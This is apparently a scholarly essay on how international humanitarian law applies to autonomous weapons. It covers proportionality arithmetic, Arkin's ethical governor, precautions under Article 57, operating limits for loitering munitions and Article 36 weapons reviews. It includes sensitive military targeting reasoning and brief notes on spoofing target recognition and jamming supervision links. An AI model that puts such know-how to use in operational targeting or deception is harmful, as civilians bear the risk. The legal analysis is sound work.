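A casualty estimate is usually a single number, which can hide very different risks. Suppose planners could attack the same enemy commander at either a farmhouse or a workshop. A strike on the farmhouse would certainly kill three civilians. There is a 3% chance that 100 people are sheltering in the workshop's cellar and would all die in a strike, and a 97% chance that the cellar is empty.

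- Farmhouse: 100% × 3 = 3 expected deaths
- Workshop: 3% × 100 = 3 expected deaths

A system that compares averages would treat these strikes as equal, and a limit of five expected deaths would allow both. A rule requiring planners to be 95% sure of killing no more than five people would also allow both, because the cellar is 97% likely to be empty. A 99% requirement would allow the farmhouse strike but not the workshop strike. Whether the workshop strike is allowed therefore depends on which statistic the designer chooses, and the Protocol does not specify which one "expected" refers to.

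Counting only harm that is more likely than not to happen would be a mistake, because it would put the harm at the workshop at zero. A force that made 100 such attacks, with independent risks, would kill 300 people on average and have about a 95% chance of causing at least one massacre. Judging every strike by its worst possible outcome would be too strict, since almost any attack in a town could go disastrously wrong.

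A commander has good reasons to treat the workshop differently even though the averages match. The commander might think the target worth three civilian lives but nowhere near 100, and so be unwilling to take even a small risk of that many deaths. But another hour of surveillance might show that the cellar is empty, which would make the workshop a much better place to attack than the farmhouse. Waiting would not save anyone at the farmhouse. A useful estimate would therefore show the range of outcomes and what information could narrow it, as well as the average.

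### A hundred strikes that each pass

Suppose a force makes 100 strikes, each expected to kill five civilians, under a limit of five expected civilian deaths per strike. Each strike is within the limit, but together they are expected to kill 500 civilians. This total is the same whether or not the risks are independent, because expected values always add up.

Errors in the estimates may also add up. An error shared by every estimate does not cancel out over many strikes, as random errors would tend to. If every estimate relies on the same outdated population table, and the real population is twice what the table shows, the expected total is closer to 1,000.

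The expected total of 500 deaths does not by itself show that the strikes are unlawful, because a hundred strikes might achieve a great deal and each might be proportionate. But a per-strike limit never requires anyone to compare the total harm with the total gain. Later strikes may also achieve less. If the first 60 strikes have broken the enemy's air defences, the last 40 may achieve little, yet they are still expected to kill 200 people.

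States have long disagreed about how much of an operation to consider at once. Britain, France, Germany and the United States, among others, want to assess the advantage of an attack "as a whole". This makes sense when the value of each strike depends on the others. Destroying one of ten radars may achieve nothing if the other nine still cover the sky, but destroying all ten may open the way for an air raid.

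The ICRC accepts this for strikes that form part of a concerted attack, such as several loitering munitions sent against one air-defence system. But it insists that the attack be a finite event with defined limits, and that unrelated strikes be justified separately. Otherwise, a commander could weigh the advantage of a whole campaign against the five deaths expected from one strike, then use the same advantage to justify each of the next 99 strikes.

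Software could keep a running total of expected civilian deaths and require the force to stop for a new assessment when it reaches, say, 50. This would make someone look at the total, though it would not settle how many deaths the operation could justify. The check is needed more as targeting speeds up, because a staff that approves 100 strikes a day has less chance to notice the accumulating harm than one that approves two.

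### Whether a machine can make the judgement

Much of estimating civilian harm is calculation. Software can work out blast radius, compare fuze settings and combine maps with population data, and the Pentagon already uses a tool that automates much of this. It is harder to estimate how many people are likely to be present, but that is a factual matter that people could check afterwards. Better data should improve these estimates.

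Better data would not settle how many civilian deaths destroying a radar would justify. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the international prosecutor thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh military advantage and civilian injury differently. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, written by people who have served in military operations and defend American practice, also acknowledges that how people weigh the two reflects their perspective.

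The ICRC holds that people cannot delegate this weighing to machines. Two main reasons support this view. Lives and military advantage have no common unit, so a program can compare them only if someone has put a value on each. The advantage also depends on things a weapon's sensors cannot detect. For example, a radar that threatened a planned raid looks the same after headquarters cancels the raid, but there may no longer be a reason to destroy it.

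One reply is that commanders do not have a common unit either. They use rough rules, such as 30 civilians for bin Laden and none for a low-level commander, and their decisions are still lawful if they are reasonable. Using numbers therefore does not automatically make a judgement unlawful, but it does not follow that a machine could choose the numbers. A commander can also depart from a rough rule when the circumstances are unusual, which a machine can do only if it recognises that they are. Language models can produce a judgement on request, but Drinkall found in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) that they differ in how much civilian harm they tolerate.

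A person can weigh civilian harm against military advantage before an autonomous weapon is used. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt has suggested programming weapons with conservative limits on civilian harm for particular types of target, which commanders could adjust to the situation. A commander might decide, for instance, that destroying a certain kind of radar in one valley during the next two hours would justify at most two civilian casualties. The weapon would estimate the civilian harm before each strike and hold its fire if the estimate exceeded the limit, without having to assess the radar's military value.

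This works only while the commander's reasons still hold. If the raid is cancelled after one hour, the limit of two deaths is out of date, so the weapon needs either a link through which someone can withdraw permission or a mission too short for much to change. The limit also has to be a maximum. If the weapon can destroy the radar without killing anyone by waiting for a car to pass, the duty to take precautions requires it to wait, even if the deaths would be within the limit.

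Making the proportionality judgement in advance is easiest to defend when the limit on civilian harm is zero. If nobody expects any civilian harm, there is nothing to weigh against the military advantage, and the commander mainly has to be confident that no civilians are in the area. As the permitted harm rises, the judgement depends more on the exact value of the target, and a limit fixed in advance becomes harder to justify. Partly for this reason, the ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to places without civilians. Schmitt's approach would allow more uses, but it would rely on commanders to set cautious limits and keep them up to date.

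### Ronald Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a more ambitious design in the late 2000s. His "ethical governor", named after the device that regulates a steam engine, is a program that sits between a robot's decision to fire and the weapon itself. In outline, it works as follows:

1. It gathers the available evidence about the target and its surroundings.
2. It checks the proposed strike against encoded prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the strike would violate any of them, it blocks the weapon.
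3. It checks that the mission's orders actually call for an attack on this target. If they do not, it also blocks the weapon.
4. It searches through the available weapons, aim points and firing positions for a combination that would be effective enough with the least collateral harm.
5. It permits the strike only if that harm is acceptable given the military importance of the target.

In one of Arkin's simulations, the governor stopped a drone from firing at fighters gathered in a cemetery because it treated the cemetery as a protected place. American forces had faced a similar choice in Afghanistan in 2006, when they saw a large group of Taliban at a funeral and did not fire. This restraint is fairly simple to encode, since the program needs only a map of protected places and a rule against firing at them.

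The search for the least harmful option is also well suited to a computer. Suppose it has three ways to attack a radar:

| Option | Chance of destroying the radar | Expected civilian casualties |
|---|---:|---:|
| Large bomb | 95% | 8 |
| Small missile | 85% | 2 |
| Small missile aimed to one side | 60% | 0 |

If the mission requires at least an 80% chance of success and permits up to three casualties, the governor chooses the small missile. If a 50% chance is enough, it aims to one side, which is predicted to harm nobody. If the mission requires 90%, only the large bomb is effective enough, and the governor blocks the strike unless someone has set the casualty limit at eight or more. The algorithm is the same in all three cases. The required chance of success and the permitted harm, both set outside the search, determine the result.

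The governor therefore depends on correct identification of the target, a reliable estimate of civilian harm and a sound figure for how much harm the target justifies. An error in any of these would carry through to the final decision. If the software mistook a bus for the radar vehicle, for example, it would find the least harmful way to attack the bus.

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, a leading critic of autonomous weapons, distinguishes an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a weapon to limit civilian harm. The hard problem is deciding whether the military advantage justifies using lethal force at all, and Sharkey says there is no objective measure for this. Human Rights Watch similarly criticised Arkin's design in 2012, arguing that weighing harm against advantage requires human judgement in each case.

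Arkin, like other supporters of autonomous weapons, would judge them against human soldiers, not perfection. That standard is reasonable for the easy problem, where researchers could compare how much harm people and programs cause when attacking the same targets. It is less helpful for the hard problem. A machine that feels no anger will not exceed its casualty limit out of revenge, but its lack of anger is no evidence that the limit is right.

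The governor's search would still be useful if people weighed civilian harm against military advantage themselves. A commander could approve a strike with a casualty limit, and the governor could then look for a less harmful way to carry it out, or block it if civilians appeared. Because the governor could not start a strike in this role, its mistakes would mainly lead to missed military opportunities. It would protect civilians less if commanders began approving doubtful strikes because they assumed it would block any unlawful ones.

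## Precautions in attack: turning a legal duty into operating limits

An attack on a lawful target can pass the proportionality test and still be illegal if the attacker fails to take a feasible precaution, such as waiting until the workers next door have gone home. For an autonomous weapon, people have to build many such precautions into the machine or its instructions before launch.

### What Article 57 requires

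Article 57 of Additional Protocol I opens with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Quéguiner (2006) points out in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that this duty covers all military operations, including troop movements, while the detailed duties that follow apply only to attacks.

Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. They must use the most effective means reasonably available to them and seek more information if they are in doubt, but they need not own the best reconnaissance equipment.

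Attackers must also choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it. In the 2003 Iraq war, American forces tried to bomb urban areas at night, when people had left the streets. In the 1991 Gulf war, pilots were advised to approach city bridges from an angle at which stray bombs should fall in the river. If several targets offer a similar advantage, attackers must pick the one that endangers civilians least, such as a remote transmission line instead of a telephone exchange in a town.

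Attackers must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit, for example because the attack depends on surprise. The user of an autonomous weapon cannot warn the people beside a particular target, because nobody yet knows which object the weapon will strike. The user may still be able to warn people to leave the whole search area.

Finally, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if new facts show that it would be unlawful. Quéguiner gives two examples from NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. After several strikes on a convoy, planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces rarely travelled in such large groups. They paused for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and called off the attack when they learned that there were civilian vehicles among the military ones. In the second case, a pilot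 who had already launched a weapon at a radar noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into some woods. Both interventions depended on people noticing something unexpected while they could still stop the attack.

### How much is feasible

"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Sari lists military considerations such as the danger to soldiers who gather more information and competing demands for surveillance aircraft. The negotiators of the Protocol rejected an absolute duty to ensure that targets are military, so Article 57 requires effort rather than a guaranteed result.

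Automation mainly affects how much time there is to take precautions. When a missile is heading for a ship, the crew has only seconds to respond because of the enemy's attack. But a force that speeds up its own targeting may create its own shortage of time. British forces tested a prototype called Project ASGARD in Estonia in 2025, and its promoters said it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch argues that a force must not create time pressure by choosing such a system and then use that pressure to excuse skipping checks. The ICRC reasons similarly about autonomous weapons that strike too fast for anyone to intervene. If a slower weapon would have allowed a precaution, choosing the faster one does not excuse omitting it.

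Supporters of faster targeting can rightly argue that speed is a military consideration when the enemy's actions limit the time available. A rocket launcher that fires and drives away within ten minutes will be gone before an hour-long check ends. But this argument does not justify rushing a strike on a fuel depot that will still be there tomorrow.

### When the attack begins

In the ICRC's view, an attack begins when the weapon is activated, and this applies separately to each thing the weapon selects and strikes. The commander must therefore judge every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and period of operation, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes in the circumstances. The ICRC finds support in a 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several of the usual rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine, before it explodes.

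The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) says instead that activating a weapon might not be an attack at all, and that firing it once might be only part of one. According to SIPRI (2023), an attack arguably starts at the earliest when the activated weapon begins comparing sensor data with its target profile, and at the latest when it applies force. In Sari's view, verification continues until the weapon has found its target, so nobody can finish weighing the expected civilian harm, or choosing the least harmful method, before then either.

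The law requires a separate assessment for each attack, so the number of assessments depends on when an attack starts and ends. If a patrol with six strikes is a single attack, one assessment might cover all six. The timing also affects whether the machine's checks can count towards the commander's duty. The ICRC reads the law as not allowing these checks to replace the commander's own assessment, while Sari reads it as allowing them to complete that assessment.

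If an attack legally begins only after the commander switches the weapon on, most of Article 57 would not yet apply at activation. The duty of constant care would still apply, and the United States does not use the later start to excuse commanders. In its example of a system that shoots down incoming projectiles, the commander assesses the risk to civilians from activating it.

The two positions differ more over what the commander has to conclude. The ICRC's test is whether every foreseeable strike would be lawful, while the American paper's test is whether the overall risk to civilians is excessive, and then whether further precautions are feasible. Taken literally, the ICRC's test could rule out any weapon that might make a mistake, but SIPRI finds that states seem to agree that the law does not require certainty. The American test could allow too much, because a low average risk can hide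 one foreseeable kind of strike that would plainly be unlawful, such as an attack on a bus that passes at the same time every day.

Either test requires the commander to understand the weapon. Participants in a SIPRI workshop thought users should know what the weapon could strike, what would trigger it, which surroundings could interfere with it, and how and when they could intervene. Users should also know the facts relevant to whether the attack is lawful, and the risk of malfunction or misidentification.

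### One munition, two missions

Suppose a loitering munition searches for truck-mounted rocket launchers, which it recognises by shape and heat. On one mission, it searches open desert for four hours, and surveillance suggests two civilian vehicles will pass. On another, it searches for 20 minutes beside a road where refugees are fleeing in 30 vehicles a minute, or 600 in all. Assume each civilian vehicle has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the target profile, and the munition does not find a real launcher first.

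The expected number of false matches is the number of civilian vehicles multiplied by the chance that each one matches. The table shows the effect of the commander changing one limit at a time. The supervisor in the last row stops nine in ten wrong strikes, so that row counts only the false matches that would still lead to a strike.

| Mission | Civilian vehicles in view | Chance per vehicle | Expected false matches |
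|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Desert, four hours | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 |
| Road, 20 minutes | 600 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.6 |
| Road, ten minutes | 300 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 |
| Search area moved away from the road | 6 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.006 |
| Road, but the munition seeks radar signals | 600 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0006 |
| Road, with a supervisor | 600 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.06 |

The road mission is much shorter but 300 times as dangerous by this measure, with about a 45% chance of at least one false match. Shortening it further would make it as safe as the desert mission only if the commander limited it to four seconds. Moving the search area or changing the type of target has a far larger effect.

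The table leaves out civilians near a real target. If a military radar is parked among the refugees, a munition that seeks radar signals will identify it correctly and may still kill the people around it. Changing the target type greatly reduces mistakes about what the munition hits, but civilians are safe from a correct hit only if they are far enough away.

The same munition may therefore be lawful to use in the desert and unlawful to use by the road. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly argues that the principle of distinction is mainly about how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves. On that view, the operating limits matter more, because they determine how a weapon is used.

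### What each limit needs from the machine

The ICRC wants a treaty to require such limits. The CCW expert group's *Rolling Text* (2025) would prohibit using a weapon when its users cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires. A limit protects civilians only if the weapon can stay within it in combat.

To limit the type of target, the munition must store an approved target profile and strike only objects that match it. Crews must be able to confirm before launch that they have loaded the right profile, and the software must not alter it in flight. The limit fails if a civilian truck gives the same sensor readings as a launcher, or if an enemy makes a decoy that does.

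A geographic limit requires the munition to compare its position with a boundary and hold fire outside it. Jamming or false satellite signals can make it miscalculate its position. A backup system that tracks the munition's own movement is harder to jam, but its errors grow with time. If it drifts by up to one kilometre an hour, the munition could be four kilometres from its calculated position by the end of the desert mission. The distance from the boundary to any village would have to be at least four kilometres plus the blast radius.

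Limiting the mission's duration requires a clock that withdraws permission to strike when the time runs out. But the commander's information may go out of date before then. For example, a blocked road might send the refugees across the search area in the third hour of the desert mission. A better design would give permission for 30 minutes at a time and renew it only after fresh surveillance. If the enemy jammed the renewal signal, however, the munition would stop striking and the force would lose the rest of the mission.

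A munition that destroys itself on impact can strike only once, but a swarm needs a shared count to stay within a limit on strikes. If its members lose contact, each may attack even though others already have. Before launch, operators could give only three members permission to strike, which would enforce a limit of three without any communication. The ICRC cites a precedent in the Convention on Cluster Munitions, whose definition of a cluster munition excludes certain weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions, if each is designed to engage a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. A cap on strikes limits the total damage, but it does not make any individual strike lawful.

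Keeping strikes away from civilians requires surveillance before launch, barriers, or sensors that detect people and stop the attack. Sensors can miss people under canvas or inside vehicles, so detecting no one does not prove that no one is there. Near the refugee road, such a sensor would block the attack almost all the time. The ICRC's proposed restriction to places without civilians would rule out that mission, and the American approach probably would too, given the risk to civilians. The two approaches would be more likely to differ over a mission in a desert that one herder crosses each day.

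To supervise a munition, a person needs a link that sends them its picture and carries back an order to abort, and enough time to use it. If the munition identifies a target two kilometres away and dives at 70 metres a second, it arrives in about 29 seconds. A supervisor who needs 15 seconds to look, decide and send the order can check one munition in that time, but not two that dive together. A requirement that a human can intervene is therefore incomplete unless it also states the number of weapons per person.

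Self-deactivation is for cases in which nobody can intervene. A timer, a lost link or low fuel can trigger it. The munition must then stop searching and make its warhead safe, or it may land as an unexploded bomb. The ICRC wants weapons that do not allow timely intervention to have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with self-deactivation as a backup. A 1907 convention already required some sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them.

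Lawyers disagree about whether such features count as precautions. SIPRI reports Germany's view that a weapon may lawfully deactivate itself. Some workshop participants regarded built-in fail-safes merely as characteristics that a commander considers when choosing a weapon. On that view, a weapon that nobody can stop could still be lawful in limited circumstances. Others replied that states must design weapons so that users can cancel an attack, since otherwise nobody could meet the duty to cancel. This argument is stronger for a weapon that flies for four hours than for one that flies for seconds, because much more can change in four hours.

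### Lists that go out of date

A no-strike list marks places that nobody may attack, such as hospitals and shelters, while a target database records what planners believe about possible targets. Both become safety components once software relies on them, because the software will apply a wrong entry the same way it applies a correct one.

In the NATO procedure that Sari describes, member nations and subordinate commands submit candidate targets. Staff build a file on each target and consult legal advisers, a board validates the target, and the joint force commander approves the final list. Because validation can come weeks before the strike, the British military manual requires constant review of target lists. It gives the example of a headquarters that stops being a military objective when its unit moves out. Danish and Norwegian manuals add that a target's place on an approved list does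 not by itself satisfy the duty to verify it. Press reports cite outdated information as one cause of the deadly 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

Entries in a target database go out of date at different rates. Suppose 2% of enemy command posts move each day. After 30 days, only about 55% (0.98³⁰) will still be where the database puts them. To keep at least 95% of these entries correct, staff would have to recheck them every two days. If only 0.1% of warehouses change use each day, rechecking them about every seven weeks would be enough. A single expiry date for the whole database would either leave too many command post entries wrong or waste effort on rechecking warehouses.

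Software could store the date of the last confirmation, apply a different expiry period to each type of target, and suspend entries that nobody had renewed. It could also compare new images with those in the file and flag signs of civilians, such as tents or a playground. It would need to distinguish "no change found" from "no new image", because users could otherwise assume that a site was unchanged when clouds had blocked the view for a week.

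An outdated target entry endangers whoever has moved in, whereas an outdated no-strike entry mostly means the attacker misses an opportunity. Staff should therefore need less evidence to add a place to the no-strike list than to remove one. Updates also have to reach every copy of the list, including any on a munition already in the air. Even a perfect list of buildings will not protect refugees on a road.

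### When protective technology becomes obligatory

Some recent work aims to catch bad information before it leads to a strike. In *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026) study tools that check whether images, audio and video are authentic, for example by looking for a signed record of their origin or a hidden watermark. They built a test set of 72,000 samples by altering each of 12,000 AI-generated items in six ways. When a decision to strike relies on images, audio or video, they propose requiring a 95% probability that the material is authentic if the area is populated, and 85% if it is uninhabited.

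Suppose a tool accepts 99% of authentic images and 1% of fakes. If only one image in ten from a source is authentic, an image that passes has about a 92% chance of being authentic. Under the proposed rule, that would be enough for a strike in the desert but not in a town, where the commander would have to look for more evidence. The thresholds are the paper's suggestions, and authenticity is only part of verification, since a genuine photograph of a launcher may be a week old.

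The United States suggests other protective uses of automation. Weapons could keep logs to help investigators, flag unusual uses for review, and record where their ammunition failed to explode so that others can clear it. *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* also describes the hope that AI will help commanders avoid unintended engagements and the risk that systems will be poorly designed or users will not understand them.

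Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states adopt safeguards. The moratorium might still allow a force to use AI only to find reasons to stop a strike. Such a tool could not nominate a target by mistake, but it could still lead to harm if staff treated the absence of a warning as proof that no civilians were present.

If a protective tool works, Article 57 may require attackers to use it. Quéguiner argues that states have no duty to buy the most precise weapons on the market, but must use those they own wherever this is practically possible and would reduce civilian harm. Sari cites the legal scholar Kimberley Trapp, who goes further and argues that states must develop the means to gather the necessary information, in proportion to their resources.

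Opponents say such a duty would hold rich armies to a higher standard than poor ones and might discourage states from developing precise weapons. Quéguiner answers that feasibility already depends on what each side has, and that armies want precision mainly for military reasons. The second answer is weaker for a tool that only detects civilians, since an army gains less from owning one. If armies had to use such tools but did not have to acquire them, an army could avoid the duty by not buying any.

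The same reasoning can favour autonomous weapons or count against them. The United States compares minefields and artillery fire with an autonomous system that attacks enemy forces entering an area, and suggests the law might require the autonomous system if it distinguishes targets better. The ICRC compares autonomous weapons with weapons that let a person intervene before the strike, and concludes that the law may require the weapons that allow intervention. Both conclusions can be right, because Article 57 requires commanders to compare all the options they have. A commander who can send either the loitering munition or a piloted drone to the refugee road cannot justify the munition by showing that artillery would have been worse.

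## Predictability: testing and legal review before use

The figures for the refugee road are based on the assumption that the munition mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a rocket launcher. A commander can rely on such an error rate only if someone has measured it. Armed forces do so by testing the weapon. Before a weapon enters service, many states must also decide whether its use would be lawful.

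### Reliability, predictability and explainability

Reliability is how consistently a weapon does what its designers intended under stated conditions. A radar-seeking munition that hits the right radar in 98 of 100 desert trials has a measured reliability of 98% in that desert. The ICRC divides an autonomous weapon's performance into four parts: whether the target profile describes military objectives, whether the sensor detects what the profile needs, whether the software and trigger respond properly, and whether the strike is accurate. If each part works 99% of the time and failures are independent, the weapon works about 96% of the time.

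Predictability is how well the user can foresee what the weapon will do in a particular place. An anti-vehicle mine that explodes under every heavy vehicle is reliable, but its user cannot predict which vehicle will set it off.

A system is explainable if people can work out why it produced a given output. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a huge number of internal settings. It may correctly identify rocket launchers in every test even though its developers cannot say which features it relies on.

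Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, warns that a good test record without a sound technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement". Thousands of successes are still good evidence of how a system performs under the test conditions, even if nobody can explain them. An explanation mainly helps to predict how the system will perform in other conditions. If every launcher in the training pictures stood on sand, for example, a classifier might learn to detect sand instead of launchers. It could then score perfectly on a desert range and fail in a forest, and nobody could predict that failure from the score alone.

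### Indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks

Customary law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users either cannot direct them at a specific military objective or cannot limit their effects as IHL requires. The separate ban on indiscriminate attacks covers how someone uses a weapon on a particular occasion.

According to the ICRC, a weapon passes the test for indiscriminate weapons only if forces can use it lawfully in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. Each attack must also be lawful in its own circumstances. For example, a weapon that seeks a certain type of troop carrier may be lawful in itself, but a commander makes an indiscriminate attack by activating it where civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it, or without knowing what else could trigger it.

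The outcome of a legal review therefore depends heavily on what counts as expected use. A munition that cannot tell army lorries from delivery vans would fail if the army expected to use it in towns, but might pass if the army bought it only to defend a closed military island. A narrow definition can make a doubtful weapon lawful, but it protects civilians only if commanders keep to it.

### Learning after activation, and swarms

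The ICRC thinks the ban on indiscriminate weapons probably covers some weapons that use machine learning. If a weapon's software can change during an attack, the weapon may use force in situations and ways its user did not foresee. The user then cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects, which the ICRC compares to firing blindly.

The ICRC has a similar worry about complex swarms. Drones that react to one another can show emergent behaviour, meaning group patterns that nobody programmed into any single drone. People can predict only the probabilities of what such a swarm will do, and the ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate its effects.

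All weapons involve probabilities, so probabilities alone cannot be the problem. Nobody can say exactly where an artillery shell aimed at a crossroads will land, but gunners can still fire lawfully because they know roughly how widely shells scatter and can find out who is inside that area. The problem arises when the user cannot set limits on what a weapon might do, or cannot judge the attack by everything that might happen within those limits.

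If a swarm of 20 munitions divides a search area among its members, nobody can predict which munition will fly where. But if each can strike only sources of radar signals listed in a fixed library, and only inside a fixed boundary, the commander knows what kinds of object they may hit and can check the area for civilians. The ICRC's conclusion seems too broad for this swarm, although the swarm's emergent behaviour could still do harm. For example, if five munitions converged on one radar, the explosions might destroy a house that a single warhead would have left standing.

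The argument is much stronger for a swarm that can add signals to its library in flight, because tests before launch would have covered only the old library. If one munition wrongly added an airport's weather radar as hostile and shared the update, all 20 might attack the radar.

Developers can avoid this problem by training the software, freezing it, testing it and deploying it unchanged. The CCW expert group's December 2025 text similarly asks states to ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, which covers the January 2026 talks, records some concern about the word "significantly".

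The concern is reasonable because a small change to a confidence threshold could double the number of civilian vehicles that match a target profile. But deleting the word could also rule out useful changes, such as a munition shrinking its search area when its position estimate becomes less certain. A better rule might let a weapon tighten its own limits but never loosen them.

No treaty sets a failure rate above which a weapon counts as indiscriminate. A single threshold would not work well anyway, because the same failure rate endangers civilians more in some settings than in others.

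### How an Article 36 review works

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The article does not prescribe a procedure, but Buchan sets out the main steps, which are roughly these:

1. The reviewers decide whether Article 36 covers the item. "Means" of warfare include equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan therefore counts target-recommending systems such as Israel's Gospel, but not software that only helps an aircraft navigate.
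2. They check whether any rule specifically prohibits or restricts it, as one does for lasers designed to blind people.
3. They check it against general rules, such as the bans on indiscriminate weapons and on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.
4. They approve it, reject it, or approve it with conditions that commanders must follow.

Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects its own targets. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewers can turn these results into a checklist for commanders.

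A legal review should start as soon as the state begins to study the weapon, and it should become more thorough during development. A state that buys a weapon must review it itself, because it cannot rely on the manufacturer's assurances or on another government's review.

Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that have joined the Protocol. Compliance seems poor, since fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews, according to a 2019 article that Buchan cites. Among states outside the Protocol, only Israel and the United States are known to conduct them. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. It reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so software that recommends targets but is not an integral part of a weapon might escape review.

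Buchan argues that even states outside the Protocol must review weapons before fielding them, because the Geneva Conventions oblige every party to ensure respect for IHL. This duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, which begins at the study stage and covers all international law that applies to the state. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey, also outside the Protocol, told the CCW group that each state should conduct reviews in line with its own obligations. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objects to draft wording that lists reviews among measures "in addition to" states' legal obligations, because many states are already legally required to conduct them.

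### What machine learning changes

Reviewers of a machine-learning system also need to know what data it was trained on. Buchan warns that incomplete, artificial or biased data can make a system behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. Testing may not reveal these flaws if the test and training images come from the same collection. If that collection contains no local farm vehicles, for instance, testers cannot use it to find out how the weapon will classify them.

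If the technical experts cannot satisfy the reviewers, Buchan suggests strict conditions, such as using the system only for defence, only in stable surroundings or only under direct human control. If those conditions are impossible or inadequate, the reviewers may have to reject the system.

An update may change a weapon so much that it counts as a new one and needs another legal review. Buchan would require another review only after a material change, such as altering defensive software so that it attacks enemy networks. Making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel would not qualify. Australia plans to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons across their whole service life.

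The size of a software update is a poor guide to whether the change is material. Retraining a classifier on a few hundred new pictures of tanks may also change how it classifies buses. The CCW group's December 2025 text calls for a review of modifications that have a "significant" impact on how a weapon finds and attacks targets, or on its expected effects. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, wants to delete "significant" because the word could exempt too many modifications from review.

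Someone has to test an update before anyone can know what it does. A practical compromise would be to put every update through the same tests and start a full legal review if the results changed noticeably or if the developers had deliberately altered how the weapon selects targets. This would catch many unintended changes without requiring lawyers to repeat the review after every minor correction.

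The ICRC also requires a new review if machine learning changes how a weapon selects or attacks targets. A weapon that retrained itself during a mission could therefore need a legal review before the mission ended, which is a strong practical reason to freeze its software before the mission starts.

A weapon's surroundings may also change while the weapon stays the same. If a commander sends Buchan's armed vehicle across rough ground in a storm, test results from calm weather no longer support its approval. Participants at an expert meeting cited by Buchan wanted users and their legal advisers to know which conditions a review had covered, so they could tell when they needed a further review and when ordinary legal advice was enough.

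### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a weapon completes 300 independent trials without attacking a wrong object. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. For *n* clean trials, the general formula is:

upper bound on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

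| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Errors in 1,000 strikes at that rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The true error rate may be much lower than the bound, but 300 error-free trials cannot rule out about 10 errors in 1,000 strikes. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free trials, or about 4,700 trials if one error occurs.

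Even 0.1% may be too high. If each trial shows the weapon one civilian vehicle, 3,000 clean trials support the rate of 1 in 1,000 used for the refugee road. At that rate, the munition had about a 45% chance of at least one false match in 20 minutes. Cutting the expected number of false matches there from 0.6 to 0.006 would require a rate of 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 clean trials to demonstrate.

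These figures also assume that the trials are independent. If testers run 30 trials at each of ten sites, and the result depends entirely on the site, they effectively have only ten trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 26%. Testing many versions of a weapon can also mislead. If a developer makes 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will pass 300 trials without a failure, so anyone judging that version needs to know about the other 19.

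Above all, the bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the tests. Suppose all 300 trials take place in clear weather but one mission in ten will be in fog. The weapon might fail every time in fog, so the tests cannot rule out an overall failure rate of about 11%. Dividing the 300 trials equally among six kinds of weather would cover more conditions, but 50 trials in fog without a failure would show only that the failure rate in fog was below about 6%.

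Simulation can provide thousands of trials cheaply, including trials of situations too dangerous to stage. But 3,000 simulated runs without a failure show only that the weapon works in the simulator, so testers still need live trials to find out whether the simulator reproduces the fog, dust and sensor faults that affect the weapon's performance.

### What changes in war

The ICRC argues that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, partly because enemies try to make them fail. Weather can also change how targets appear to the weapons' sensors. Snow can hide a launcher's outline, and a cold night can alter the contrast between its engine and the ground. Testers can at least list such conditions in advance and test the weapons in many of them.

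Deception is harder to sample in tests. Buchan cites an example in which someone alters a school bus so that software misclassifies it as a military transport vehicle. An enemy could also put a transmitter that imitates a military radar on the roof of an apartment block, and jam the supervisor's link to the weapon so that nobody could call off the strike.

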